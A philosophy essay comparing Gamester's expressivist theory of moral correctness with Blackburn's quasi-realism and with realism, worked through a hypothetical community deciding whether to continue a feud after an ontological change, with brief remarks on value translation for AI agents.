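| Accepting T2 or staying undecided | Nothing | Rejecting T2 |
| Rejecting T2 or staying undecided | Nothing | Accepting T2 |
| Accepting T2 or rejecting it | Nothing | Nothing |

Gamester's theory, in its simplest version, uses my own improvement set, W:

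- It is determinately correct to judge that p if and only if W favours p.
- It is determinately incorrect to judge that p if and only if W favours not-p.

If W favours neither, it is indeterminate whether p. Gamester explains indeterminacy with the example of touching someone's shoulder to get their attention. A tap is clearly permissible and a punch clearly isn't, but between them are degrees of force that are neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. He thinks we shouldn't expect further inquiry to favour a verdict on these, just as more information would not help someone decide whether a reddish-orange patch is red. The rows that combine one verdict with staying undecided fit acts near the edge of this unclear range. Inquiry into such an act might, for example, find it permissible or leave the matter open, but could never find it impermissible.

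Gamester distinguishes what makes a judgement correct from what makes an act wrong. If the feud is wrong, the killing is still what makes it wrong. But he also holds that it is determinately correct to judge that p if and only if it is determinately the case that p. So the feud is determinately wrong if and only if W favours the judgement that it is wrong. Claims of this kind make expressivism resemble an ideal observer theory, and Gamester explicitly accepts this one as part of a substantive theory.

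### Three outlooks after the change

Gamester doesn't discuss changes of ontology, but the ancestor community gives a simple case. Suppose a member has just stopped believing that the ancestors are around and has no view about T2. Call her outlook a. She admires people who know their family's history and stand by its commitments, and people who notice the suffering of others.

She could spend the winter reading the family papers, which would lead her to outlook b, where she accepts T2 and regards visits to the neighbours as weakness. Or she could visit the neighbours' children, which would lead her to outlook c, where she rejects T2 and regards reading the family papers as a way of nursing a grievance. By a's standards, both b and c are improvements. Suppose that no other outlook is better than b by b's standards, or better than c by c's.

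The improvement set of a is then {a, b, c}. This set favours neither accepting nor rejecting T2, because nobody at c can reach a stable point for accepting it and nobody at b can reach one for rejecting it. On this theory, it is indeterminate whether the community should adopt T2.

Now suppose the case is the same except that, at c, she still thinks well of people who know their history. By the standards of c, a person who had also read the papers would have a better outlook, and reading them would lead her to b. Outlook c is then no longer stable, and each of the three outlooks either is b or can lead to it, so the set favours T2. While she is at c, she is mistaken to reject T2, although the step that took her there was an improvement by her own standards.

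The table includes two more variations. In the first, c and b each lead to the other. In the second, both lead to a new outlook, d, which stays undecided about T2 permanently.

| Steps from one outlook to a better one | Stable outlooks | What the set favours | Should the community adopt T2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b, a to c | b and c | Nothing | Indeterminate |
| a to b, a to c, c to b | b | T2 | Yes |
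| a to b, a to c, b to c, c to b | None | Nothing | Indeterminate |
| a to b, a to c, b to d, c to d | d | Nothing | Indeterminate |

Nothing about b differs between the first two rows, and a person at b has the same reasons for keeping the feud in both. Yet whether T2 is correct depends on whether people at c would count reading the papers as an improvement. This is hard to accept if one thinks the case for the feud depends on the great-grandfather, the neighbours and the harm the raids do. Gamester can say that he is explaining when a judgement about the feud is correct, not what makes the feud right, but it is still strange that a fact about the opponents' standards should settle the matter.

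Neither the number of routes to an outlook nor the probability that anyone will take them makes a difference. If a thousand sequences of improvements led to giving up the feud and one led to keeping it for good, the set would not favour giving it up. Complacent outlooks therefore have a surprising amount of influence. An outlook that ranks no other above itself has an improvement set that contains only itself, so it is a stable point for everything it accepts. Suppose a series of steps, each of which seems good to the member when she takes it, ends in a complacent outlook on which there is no reason to feed old people. Her improvement set then no longer favours feeding them, whatever happens on the other routes.

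Gamester considers a related objection, that his theory makes too many moral questions indeterminate. He replies that stable disagreement may be rare. Intelligent people defend eating meat, for example, but he suspects that their opinion always rests on some lack of information, sensitivity or coherence, and that proper reflection could change it. This seems plausible for people who value those qualities. But the definition requires that reflection be an improvement by the believer's own standards, and a complacent person doesn't see it as one. A stricter definition could count only changes that really are improvements, as Blackburn's principle (I) does. But whether a change is an improvement is a moral question, so the theory would no longer explain correctness in non-moral terms.

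### When each branch recognises the other

Branching of this kind was one of Blackburn's reasons, in *Spreading the Word*, for hesitating to define moral truth by improvement. *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (McDowell 1988) explains why truth was at stake. On Blackburn's account, people approve and disapprove of one another's sensibilities and argue about these responses. A moral remark can be true because the sensibility behind it stands up to criticism. In McDowell's view, the idea that no sensibility is better than another threatens this kind of truth. If that idea were right, even universal agreement would mean no more than everyone's coming to prefer the same flavour of ice cream.

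According to the book review *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, it seems to follow from quasi-realism that different attitudes will lead to different ethics, "each with an equal claim to truth". This might mean only that a rival to human ethics is possible in the abstract. It would matter more if it legitimised the ethics of human groups in actual conflict, such as two families, or two halves of one family, who disagree about a feud. On Gamester's theory, T2 and its rival are not both correct, because the set favours neither. That seems better than calling both correct, since the community cannot both continue the feud and end it.

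Criticism might remove one of the branches. McDowell reads Blackburn as deriving some constraints on sensibilities from the purpose of ethics, which is to help secure goods such as social order and co-operation. The feud destroys co-operation between the clans, which counts against b. But a common enemy may help the members of a clan co-operate with each other, so the constraint doesn't clearly rule b out unless it already gives weight to the neighbours.

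Recognising that two branches are equally good may itself be a reason to leave both. Gamester mentions the *conciliationist* view that a person who disagrees with an equally good judge should suspend judgement. Suppose that people at b and at c both accept this norm and come to see each other as equals. By their own standards, each could then improve by giving up their verdict. So neither b nor c was stable, and both lead to the undecided outlook d, as in the last row of the table. Horgan and Timmons defend the opposite norm, that a person may reasonably keep an opinion when an equal disagrees. On that norm, b and c can remain stable even when the people at each see those at the other as equals.

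Gamester points out that suspending judgement reduces disagreement without reducing indeterminacy. At d, nobody accepts or rejects T2, so the members no longer disagree, but they have not answered the question.

He does not discuss a further possibility. People who see that the two branches are equally good might conclude that the community may adopt T2 or not, an answer that neither side had considered. This differs from having no view. If everyone at b and c could reach a stable point for the view that T2 is optional, that view would be determinately correct, and the claim that the community *must* adopt T2 would be determinately incorrect.

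This would be a good way to settle many questions, such as which of two songs to sing at the graveside, but it is a poor way to settle the feud. Someone who thinks the raids are murder can't treat "you may raid or not, as you like" as a compromise, because it gives her opponents nearly everything they wanted. She would see accepting it as an improvement only if she no longer gave the children's deaths the weight she gives them at c.

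### Whose improvements count

So far W has been the improvement set of whoever is stating the theory. Suppose the woman has outlook b and her cousin has outlook c, and neither ranks any outlook above their own. Her improvement set, {b}, supports T2, and his, {c}, supports rejecting it. If she states the theory using her set, T2 is determinately correct, and his efforts to improve his outlook can only confirm him in a mistake. Egan objected to this asymmetry. Gamester agrees that it would be arbitrary of her to give her outlook a special status just because it is hers.

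His solution is to combine improvement sets. The union {b, c} favours a judgement only if both her set and his favour it, so it favours neither T2 nor its rejection. The question is then indeterminate whether she or he states the theory.

She doesn't have to combine her set with everyone's. If her cousin's outlook is worse by her standards, because he is less informed or less coherent, she has a reason for leaving him out that doesn't depend on whose outlook it is. If his outlook is as good as hers, or her norms don't settle which is better, she has no such reason and must include him. Gamester therefore thinks Bex-Priestley was half right to accept the asymmetry. Gamester is less sympathetic to Lenman's refusal to call the distant Others wrong, and asks what Lenman would say if the Others came to Earth and we had to live with them.

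The woman may also be mistaken about which outlooks are reasonable. Gamester treats this as another moral question, so he applies his method to it. Let W* be the union of the improvement sets of all the outlooks that W favours judging reasonable. In the final version of the theory, it is determinately correct to judge that p if and only if W* favours p, and determinately incorrect if and only if W* favours not-p.

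This version has an awkward consequence in the example of the three outlooks. Suppose people at b and c think each other unreasonable, and both look back on a as mere confusion. Then the improvement set of a does not favour calling any of the three reasonable. If no other outlook passes the test either, W* is empty. An empty set favours every judgement and its negation, because it contains no outlook that could fail the condition. Gamester notes that W* contains W as long as W favours judging one's present outlook reasonable, but the example shows that this condition can fail. The simplest repair is to always add one's own improvement set to W*. T2 is then indeterminate, as it should be.

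This answers Egan only for people who would go on regarding each other as reasonable, because each counts the other's improvements as heavily as their own. If the woman and her cousin each dismiss the other, her version of W* contains b and leaves out c, and his does the reverse. Each can then say that their own conviction is determinately correct and the other's determinately incorrect. Gamester calls her asymmetry principled because it rests on qualities such as information and sensitivity, not on whose outlook it is. But the cousin and Caligula can each appeal to their own list of qualities.

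McDowell's discussion suggests that such mutual dismissal may be hard to avoid. He doubts that anyone can rank sensibilities from a standpoint outside them. To say that one person has a better sense of humour than another, we rely on our idea of what is really funny, and McDowell thinks that moral criticism can use moral ideas in the same way. On this view, the cousin can say that his outlook is better because it gives the neighbours' children the weight they deserve, without finding a neutral test of sensitivity. The woman can equally say that hers gives the dead man the loyalty he deserves. Gamester assumes that higher-order norms are generally about non-moral features of outlooks, but admits that this is controversial for qualities like sensitivity and maturity. If he is wrong, a person's ranking of outlooks may depend on her answer to the question in dispute.

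McDowell also holds that anyone who wants to speak of moral truth must be able to distinguish giving someone a reason from manipulating them. Gamester defines accessibility by comparing a person's outlooks before and after a step, without mentioning how the person gets from one to the other. If the woman at c would admire the outlook at b, b is accessible from c even if only a hypnotist could take her there. A defender could require that a person be able to take each step for reasons, but would then need an account of reasons that works across an ontological crisis.

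The woman still can't think that a conviction W favours is determinately incorrect. Once W* includes W, it can favour only what W favours, so other people's improvement sets can show her at most that the conviction is not determinately correct. Gamester replies that she can still have the thought on the assumption that expressivism is false. If moral facts existed independently of anyone's attitudes, nothing would guarantee that her improvement set favoured the truth about them. An expressivist can accept this conditional because she denies that there are such facts. If she is only 90 per cent sure of expressivism, she can even assign some of her doubt about the feud to the possibility that expressivism is false. This makes the thought coherent, but it turns an ordinary moral worry into a worry about metaethics.

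Like Bex-Priestley, Gamester counts this immunity as an advantage against sceptics, but an ontological crisis makes it less attractive. When terms like "sensitivity" have no agreed meaning in the new ontology, a person's higher-order norms will more often fail to rank two outlooks. Under Gamester's rule, the person must then count both as reasonable, and each outlook added can reduce but never increase the number of judgements that W* favours. So the more an ontological crisis disturbs people's standards, the fewer translations they can call mistaken. That seems right for the question whether a family life is "someone", but wrong for raids that kill children, which don't become harder to judge because people have a new theory of persons.

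### Acting without a verdict

The community has to do something about the feud this year even if the question is indeterminate. Gamester says that when improvement could lead to either verdict, inquiry seems pointless for settling that question, and "you might as well flip a coin", though inquiry may have other benefits, such as making one's opinions fit together better. He leaves open which attitude to take to an indeterminate claim. On one view, people should neither accept nor reject it, and on another, they may do either.

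The members can narrow the question before anyone flips a coin. T2 is a collection of practices, and an improvement set can favour some of them without favouring the whole collection. Suppose that people at b and c permanently agree that the community should tend the graves, feed the old and keep its promises. Then the improvement set of a favours all three practices, because every outlook in it is b or c, or can reach one of them. Only the feud is indeterminate. The members can keep up the other practices now, and under the theory they are as entitled as anyone to call them correct.

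Flipping a coin about the feud also assumes that the members know the matter is indeterminate. To them, indeterminacy looks much like a question they haven't finished thinking about. A member at c who hasn't yet noticed that she values family history will think that c is stable, although it leads to b. Nobody can survey all the ways in which the members might come to think better by their own lights, so nobody can know that the improvement set favours neither verdict. The members therefore have a reason to keep inquiring and to prefer choices they can reverse. They can end a truce if they come to accept T2, but they can't undo a killing if they come to reject it. Supporters of the feud may reply that every year of truce wrongs the great-grandfather, but they can resume the feud later, so the truce is a smaller loss to them than a mistaken raid would be to the others.

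Indeterminacy between two plans doesn't make every mixture of them acceptable. If the members flip a coin, they should flip it only once, because a new toss every spring would have them pursue the feud in some years and drop it in others. The neighbours would have no reason to trust the peace, and the debt would never be settled, so both sides might well think this worse than a fixed policy of either kind.

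De Blanc's agent can divide its time more easily. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the correct reading of its old goal sends it to location 4 or location 5. Neither reading gives any value to locations 1, 2 and 3, so the agent should leave them either way. If it then moves back and forth between 4 and 5, it spends half its time where each reading would send it. But it must settle on this arrangement before it adopts one of the readings as its goal, because afterwards it will rank no alternative above the goal it has adopted. Its improvement set will contain only itself, and by the simple version of Gamester's test it will have chosen correctly whichever reading it chose.

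## How the expressivist standard compares with realist correctness

A moral realist will find it hard to believe that de Blanc's agent translates its goal correctly whichever reading it adopts. On a realist view, an agent can meet every standard it has and still end up with the wrong values. Realist correctness has three marks:

- *Independence.* Nobody's attitudes determine which translation is right. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, reports that many realists follow Russ Shafer-Landau, for whom moral standards fix the moral facts independently of any actual or hypothetical human perspective.
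- *Selectivity.* One translation is right, or a few are, and the rest are mistaken.
- *Explanation.* Moral facts explain why the right translation is right.

A realist of this kind can't define the right translation as the one that improved members of the ancestor community would accept, because that would make correctness depend on a hypothetical perspective.

### Wrong even if everyone approved

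Quasi-realists want to assert independence themselves, partly because people ordinarily believe in it and partly because their theory would otherwise look like subjectivism. Blackburn's strategy is to treat "the feud would be wrong even if we all approved of it" as a moral judgement in its own right. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides the strategy into four steps. His example is kicking dogs, but the steps work the same way for the feud:

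1. "The feud is wrong because we disapprove of it" means the same as "if we didn't disapprove of the feud, it wouldn't be wrong".
2. A quasi-realist theory of conditionals identifies the attitude that this conditional expresses.
3. A quasi-realist theory of negation identifies the attitude that its denial expresses.
4. Both the conditional and its denial are therefore moral claims, and Blackburn rejects the conditional because he opposes the attitude it expresses.

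Someone who accepts the conditional is ready to stop condemning the feud wherever people approve of it. Blackburn finds this way of condemning repugnant. Gibbard makes the same argument in terms of plans. To judge that kicking dogs for fun is wrong independently of us is to plan not to kick them even in situations where one approves of it.

Some plans sensibly depend on people's attitudes. A woman in the community might plan to sing whatever the family likes at the graveside, so the right song would change if their tastes changed. She might also plan never to raid the neighbours, whatever anyone thinks of raiding, while her cousin might plan to raid whenever the clan approves. The two disagree about how to live, and expressivism gives no reason to prefer the cousin's plan.

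Berker thinks the strategy fails at step 1, since a "because" claim is not equivalent to a conditional. Suppose only happiness matters and some act maximises it. The conditionals hold in both directions: if the act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. Yet the act is required because it maximises happiness, and not the other way round. Cases with a backup raise another problem. Suppose the feud is wrong because the clan disapproves of it, but if the clan came to approve, the neighbours' disapproval would make it wrong instead. The feud would then be wrong even if the clan approved, although its wrongness would depend on someone's attitudes either way.

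Berker's repair starts from a different use of "because", which introduces the basis of an attitude, as in "she dislikes him because he lies". On a simple version of this idea, a member who says that the feud is wrong because it kills children expresses disapproval based on her belief that it does. If she denies that people's disapproval makes it wrong, she is refusing to base her own disapproval on theirs. This seems the right kind of account, but it needs a way to deal with hearsay, since a child may disapprove of the feud because her mother does, without thinking that her mother's disapproval makes it wrong.

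According to Berker, most of Blackburn's critics have attacked the last step instead. They say that "the feud is wrong because we disapprove of it" also has a metaethical reading, which expressivists have to accept. The best reply is that expressivists use attitudes to explain people's moral *judgements*, not the wrongness of the feud. Similarly, a scientist can explain how my brain produces the belief that there is a log on the path without implying that the log depends on my brain. The comparison is imperfect, because a full explanation of my belief would also mention the log, while an expressivist can explain a moral judgement without mentioning wrongness.

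### Creeping minimalism

Deflationism about truth leads easily to deflationism about much else. As Chamberlain describes it, anyone who grants that it is true that torture is wrong can also say that people believe it, that it is a fact, and that torture has the property of wrongness. For a quasi-realist, all of these remarks express disapproval of torture. So when a realist says that T2 is wrong, that this is a fact, and that it would be a fact whatever anyone thought, Blackburn can agree with all three claims.

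If expressivists and realists accept all the same sentences, it is hard to say what they disagree about, or whether expressivists mean anything weaker than realists do by "mistaken". Dreier named this the problem of *creeping minimalism* in 2004 ("minimalism" is another word for deflationism).

Dreier's solution, as Golub summarises it in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, is to compare how realists and expressivists explain what it is to have a normative belief. Realists refer to normative facts and properties, while expressivists refer to attitudes that resemble desires. For example, they would explain differently why the cousin's judgement that T2 is wrong is about wrongness and not, say, expense. Boyd could answer that a certain property regulates the way the cousin uses the word "wrong". Gibbard would answer that the cousin plans not to do what T2 recommends.

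Dreier's proposal needs some adjustment, and *Solving the Problem of Creeping Minimalism* calls it "almost correct". Error theorists think that moral judgements are about properties that nothing has, so they don't explain those judgements by moral facts either, yet they aren't expressivists. The difference may lie in whether an explanation treats the judgement as representing a property, even one that nothing has. *Quasirealism as Semantic Dispensability* separates the explanation of *why* a judgement has its content from the explanation of *what* its content is, and holds that only the second kind distinguishes the two sides. On this view, a realist can think that "wrong" came to refer to wrongness because people used the word in making plans. She agrees with Gibbard about how the word got its meaning, but she has to mention a property to say what it means.

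So expressivists can match part of the explanation mark. If someone asks why the feud is wrong, both sides can answer that it kills children. They disagree about what moral thought is, but that disagreement gives a member no extra reason for or against any translation. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, also narrows the gap, starting from the realist side. Critics often charge realists with relativism if they reduce moral properties to other properties, much as the Moral Twin Earth argument does. Streumer argues that these realists can reply as quasi-realists do, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. He may be right about most arguments over the feud, but the difference seems larger when someone asks how the members could have found out the truth.

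### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that value depends on our attitudes, argued in 2006 that realists can't explain how evolved creatures would come to know truths about value that don't depend on those attitudes. In 2011 she applied the same argument to quasi-realists, who also say that there are such truths.

1. Quasi-realists say that some normative truths hold independently of us.
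2. Evolution has strongly influenced what human beings value.
3. Either evolution pushed our values towards those truths, or it pushed them away from the truths or in some unrelated direction.
4. We have no good reason to think that it pushed them towards the truths. Valuing survival helped people to leave descendants whether or not survival is really valuable.
5. So we are probably hopeless at recognising independent normative truths.

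Quasi-realists can't accept this conclusion, because they set out to preserve ordinary moral confidence. Street contrasts values with objects such as logs. People who failed to notice logs tripped over them and got hurt, so we have to mention logs to explain why we notice them. She adds that Neurath's method of using some values to repair others won't solve the problem, since badly mistaken values are still badly mistaken after we make them more coherent.

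The community's customs could have a history of this kind. Perhaps clans that took revenge lost fewer cattle to thieves, and clans that fed their old people had someone who remembered where to find water in a drought. That would explain why members support both practices, whether or not either is right.

Blackburn replies that Street has replaced an ordinary idea of independence with an extravagant one. When two people with different standards each say that some things would be wrong even if they approved of them, each is judging by her present sentiments while imagining that she had others. This does not commit them to a truth that only someone with no values could see. To check whether evolution led us to moral truths, Blackburn starts with some that he is sure of, such as that happiness is better than misery, and asks how evolution could have given us the corresponding sentiments. A member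 of the community can reason the same way and conclude that the clan's history gave it a true opinion about old people and a false one about revenge.

He also argues that Street's own theory is open to her objection. She allows that people can correct their values by reflecting on them, so she must admit that something could be wrong even if they think it isn't. This part of the reply is weaker, because Street can say that such an error is a departure from what a person's own values support. The truth would then be independent of the person's present opinion but not of all their attitudes.

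Gibbard distinguishes *vast* realism, which treats normative facts as facts like any others, from *tempered* realism, which holds that they are independent of us but that we can know them without a scientific account of how we detect them. He agrees with Street that vast realism leads to scepticism, and his own account imitates tempered realism.

Expressivism gives Gibbard a reason to lower the standard, though he may seem to have lowered it just far enough to pass. We want to know how a thermometer responds to temperature because its readings are supposed to indicate temperature. If judging that the feud is wrong is planning not to fight, the judgement doesn't indicate anything, so it isn't a defect that we can't explain how it tracks something. But the members can then check their moral opinions only against their other opinions. Some realists have the same limitation. Street distinguishes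 realists who think that normative facts play no part in causal explanations from those who identify normative facts with natural facts, as water is identical with H₂O. Only the second group could offer the members a causal check, and they would first have to establish which natural facts are the moral ones.

### How many translations are right

In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo (2022) suggests replacing the yes-or-no question about realism with the question of how far the results converge when people reasonably restate their values in better ontologies. On his account, realists expect only a few outcomes, or perhaps just one, while anti-realists expect many.

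In Ngo's example of convergence, an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian who cares about everyone's both become convinced that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change. The egoist no longer has a single future self to care about, so he starts to value the experiences of people who are partly him, and his values move closer to the utilitarian's. In Ngo's example of divergence, two people who refuse to coerce others come to believe that each of them consists of many subagents with different aims. They then have to decide whether it counts as coercion when the subagent concerned with morality makes the others feel guilty. One decides that only coercing other people matters, and the other starts trying to be less hard on himself.

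The community's move to w₃, the world with no separate persons, could reduce disagreement among its members or create it. A woman who cared only about her own clan may find that the neighbours belong to the same family life, which brings her closer to agreeing with her cousin. But two members who were equally devoted to the family may disagree about whether to extend their loyalty to all of that life or only to the branch that tends these graves.

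Ngo needs some limit on what counts as reasonable, because otherwise an agent could pretend to have the old ontology and act on its old values. He asks whether people's standards of reasonableness also converge as ontologies improve. If they do, we can define "reasonable" by the point they converge on, but if they strongly diverge, nothing limits what counts as reasonable. He is more hopeful about this convergence than about moral convergence, because fields such as probability theory and game theory place increasingly strong constraints on rational behaviour.

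Ngo's realism differs from the kind with the three marks, which treats convergence as at most evidence of an independent truth. All human beings might converge on T2 because they all enjoy revenge, and a realist in the usual sense could still say that they were all wrong. People might also disagree forever even though one of them was right.

For an anti-realist, though, convergence can select among translations without any such truth. On Gamester's theory, a translation is determinately incorrect if everyone's improvements lead to its rejection, but the question is indeterminate if improvements branch. A critic who follows Blackburn can say that T4 is right and its rivals are wrong without waiting for convergence. But she says so as one party to the dispute, whereas a realist thinks the facts determine which translation is right, whoever is speaking.

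The comparison also depends on how much a person should trust her own answer when others disagree. In Chamberlain's example, you calculate that 18 per cent of $45 is $8.10, but your friends all get $8.20. Most people would become less sure. But someone who thinks homosexuality is permissible doesn't usually waver on learning that many people disagree, even if they don't disagree because of different beliefs about other facts. Chamberlain argues that this is a problem for realists who compare moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge, and that quasi-realism better explains why it is rational to stand firm. Realists could reply that we have moral reasons not to reconsider some opinions, a suggestion Chamberlain takes from Fritz and McPherson.

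Members of the community have more reason to stand firm on some opinions than on others. For example, a member has good reason not to reconsider whether it is wrong to kill children just because half the clan disagrees, but much less reason to stand firm on whether a family life is "someone", a question she had never heard of until recently.

### If every improvement leads to T2

In most cases, a quasi-realist can say what a realist would say about a mistaken translation. The two standards differ on whether T2 could still be wrong if every way of becoming better informed, more sympathetic or more coherent, from every starting point, ends in permanent acceptance of T2, including the feud.

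A realist can say that T2 is still wrong, because the outlook these improvements lead to is one more hypothetical perspective. On Gamester's theory T2 can't be wrong, because it is determinately correct. Blackburn accepts that a conviction is true if nothing that really is an improvement would undermine it, so a follower of his who thinks T2 is wrong has to deny that all of these changes are improvements. She might insist that any process that ends in killing the neighbours' children has gone wrong somewhere, even if she can't find the faulty step. She is entitled to that moral claim, but in making it she rejects the description of the case, whereas a realist can accept the description and still condemn T2.

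| Situation | Realist | Follower of Blackburn | Gamester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now approves of T2, but everyone's improvements lead to its rejection | T2 can be wrong | T2 can be wrong | T2 is wrong |
| The members' improvements lead to T2, and an outside critic's lead to its rejection | T2 can be wrong | T2 can be wrong | T2 is wrong if the critic's standards rank the members' outlooks as worse, and otherwise indeterminate |
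| Everyone's improvements lead to T2 | T2 can be wrong | T2 is right, if all the changes really are improvements | T2 is right |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is suspicious of the claim that normative truth is whatever our inquiry would end with. Such an inquiry sounds unconstrained to him, as if it could veer towards "maximize bricks!" and that would become the right goal because the inquiry ended there. Gamester's theory has this consequence if every series of steps that people approve of leads to bricks. Blackburn can say now that a future devoted to bricks would be a decline.

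It is unclear how much the realist gains here. The case stipulates that no inquiry will ever reveal that T2 is wrong, so a realist who condemns it must say that even the best possible inquirers could never discover the truth. Street expects independent truths to be out of reach in this way. The realist may answer that a star too distant for any telescope still has a mass, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that moral truths are like the masses of stars.

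### Choosing without knowing which standard applies

An agent that has to choose a translation can't discover, by thinking harder, that it is in the last of these situations and that T2 is wrong anyway. The standards still give it different reasons for thinking in a systematic way. Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should try to fit a smooth curve to her moral judgements. He uses three claims that many people find plausible:

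- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

A realist whose value judgments are inconsistent has to give up one of them, because independent facts can't be inconsistent. She can also treat her intuitions as data, and prefer simple principles for the same reason that scientists prefer simple curves. An anti-realist has no independent facts to map, so why shouldn't she just do whatever seems best in each case? Carlsmith doesn't think she can answer by saying that she happens to like consistency, because consistency would then be one preference to weigh against others, and philosophers treat it as a strict requirement. He sees some merit in the reply that general principles help in new situations, but notes that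 intuition often gives an answer there, and that people can deal with other cases when they arise.

For the community, such a case has arisen. In w₃ the members' intuitions are silent or divided, so they have to extend their old judgements somehow. To see how little those judgements settle, think of two of them as the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and of w₃ as the position x = 2. For any number c, the curve

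y = x + cx(x − 1)

passes through both points. At x = 2 its value is 2 + 2c, which could be anything. A realist who believes that moral truth is simple has a reason to choose c = 0, although she needs some argument for that belief. An expressivist can prefer the straight line because it is easier to teach to children or to remember in a quarrel. These are good reasons for choosing it, but they don't show that someone who chose another curve has made a mistake.

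Wei Dai advises against depending on an answer to the metaethical question. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he compares metaethics with cryptography, where experts warn amateurs not to rely on codes of their own design. As an intern, he quickly broke a random number generator that another department planned to use in a product. Overconfidence is just as easy in philosophy, where mistakes are harder to prove. Dai objects to building highly consequential systems on new metaethical ideas, not to the ideas themselves. He recommends that designers of AI safety schemes explain why their scheme would have a good or acceptable outcome under each plausible metaethical view.

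Dai thinks that if realism is true, it would be pointless to align an AI with human values, because the AI ought to find and follow the moral facts. But designing it to look for such facts would be disastrous if there are none. He also thinks that if noncognitivism (the family of views that includes expressivism) is true, people can't be wrong about their values, so an AI wouldn't need to help them think. A design based on that assumption would be disastrous if they can be wrong. His account of noncognitivism is fair to its cruder forms but not to Gibbard or Blackburn, who both insist that people make moral mistakes. A designer who agreed with them would have much the same reason as a realist to build an AI that helped people notice their errors.

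A truce already seemed the safer choice if the question about the feud is indeterminate, and it also passes Dai's test on the other views. If realism is true, a truce gives the members time to discover whether the feud is wrong, and if Blackburn is right, it gives them time to hear the neighbours' account and become better judges.

*Realism and Rationality* argues that a committed anti-realist couldn't be uncertain about what she ought to do, since on her view there are no normative facts to be uncertain about. Quasi-realists would dispute this, but few people should be so committed to anti-realism. Suppose a member is 80 per cent confident of expressivism and 20 per cent confident of realism, and believes that every improvement leads to T2. She also thinks that if realism is true, there is an even chance that human reflection is unreliable about revenge and T2 is wrong. She should then assign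 a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to T2 being wrong in a way that no inquiry could reveal.

That doubt would be a reason for caution about killing people, but not for thinking T4 more likely to be right than T2, because she could have had the same doubt about T4 if every improvement had led to it. To favour either one on these grounds, she would need to know in which direction reflection tends to go wrong, and then she could correct for it when she reflected.
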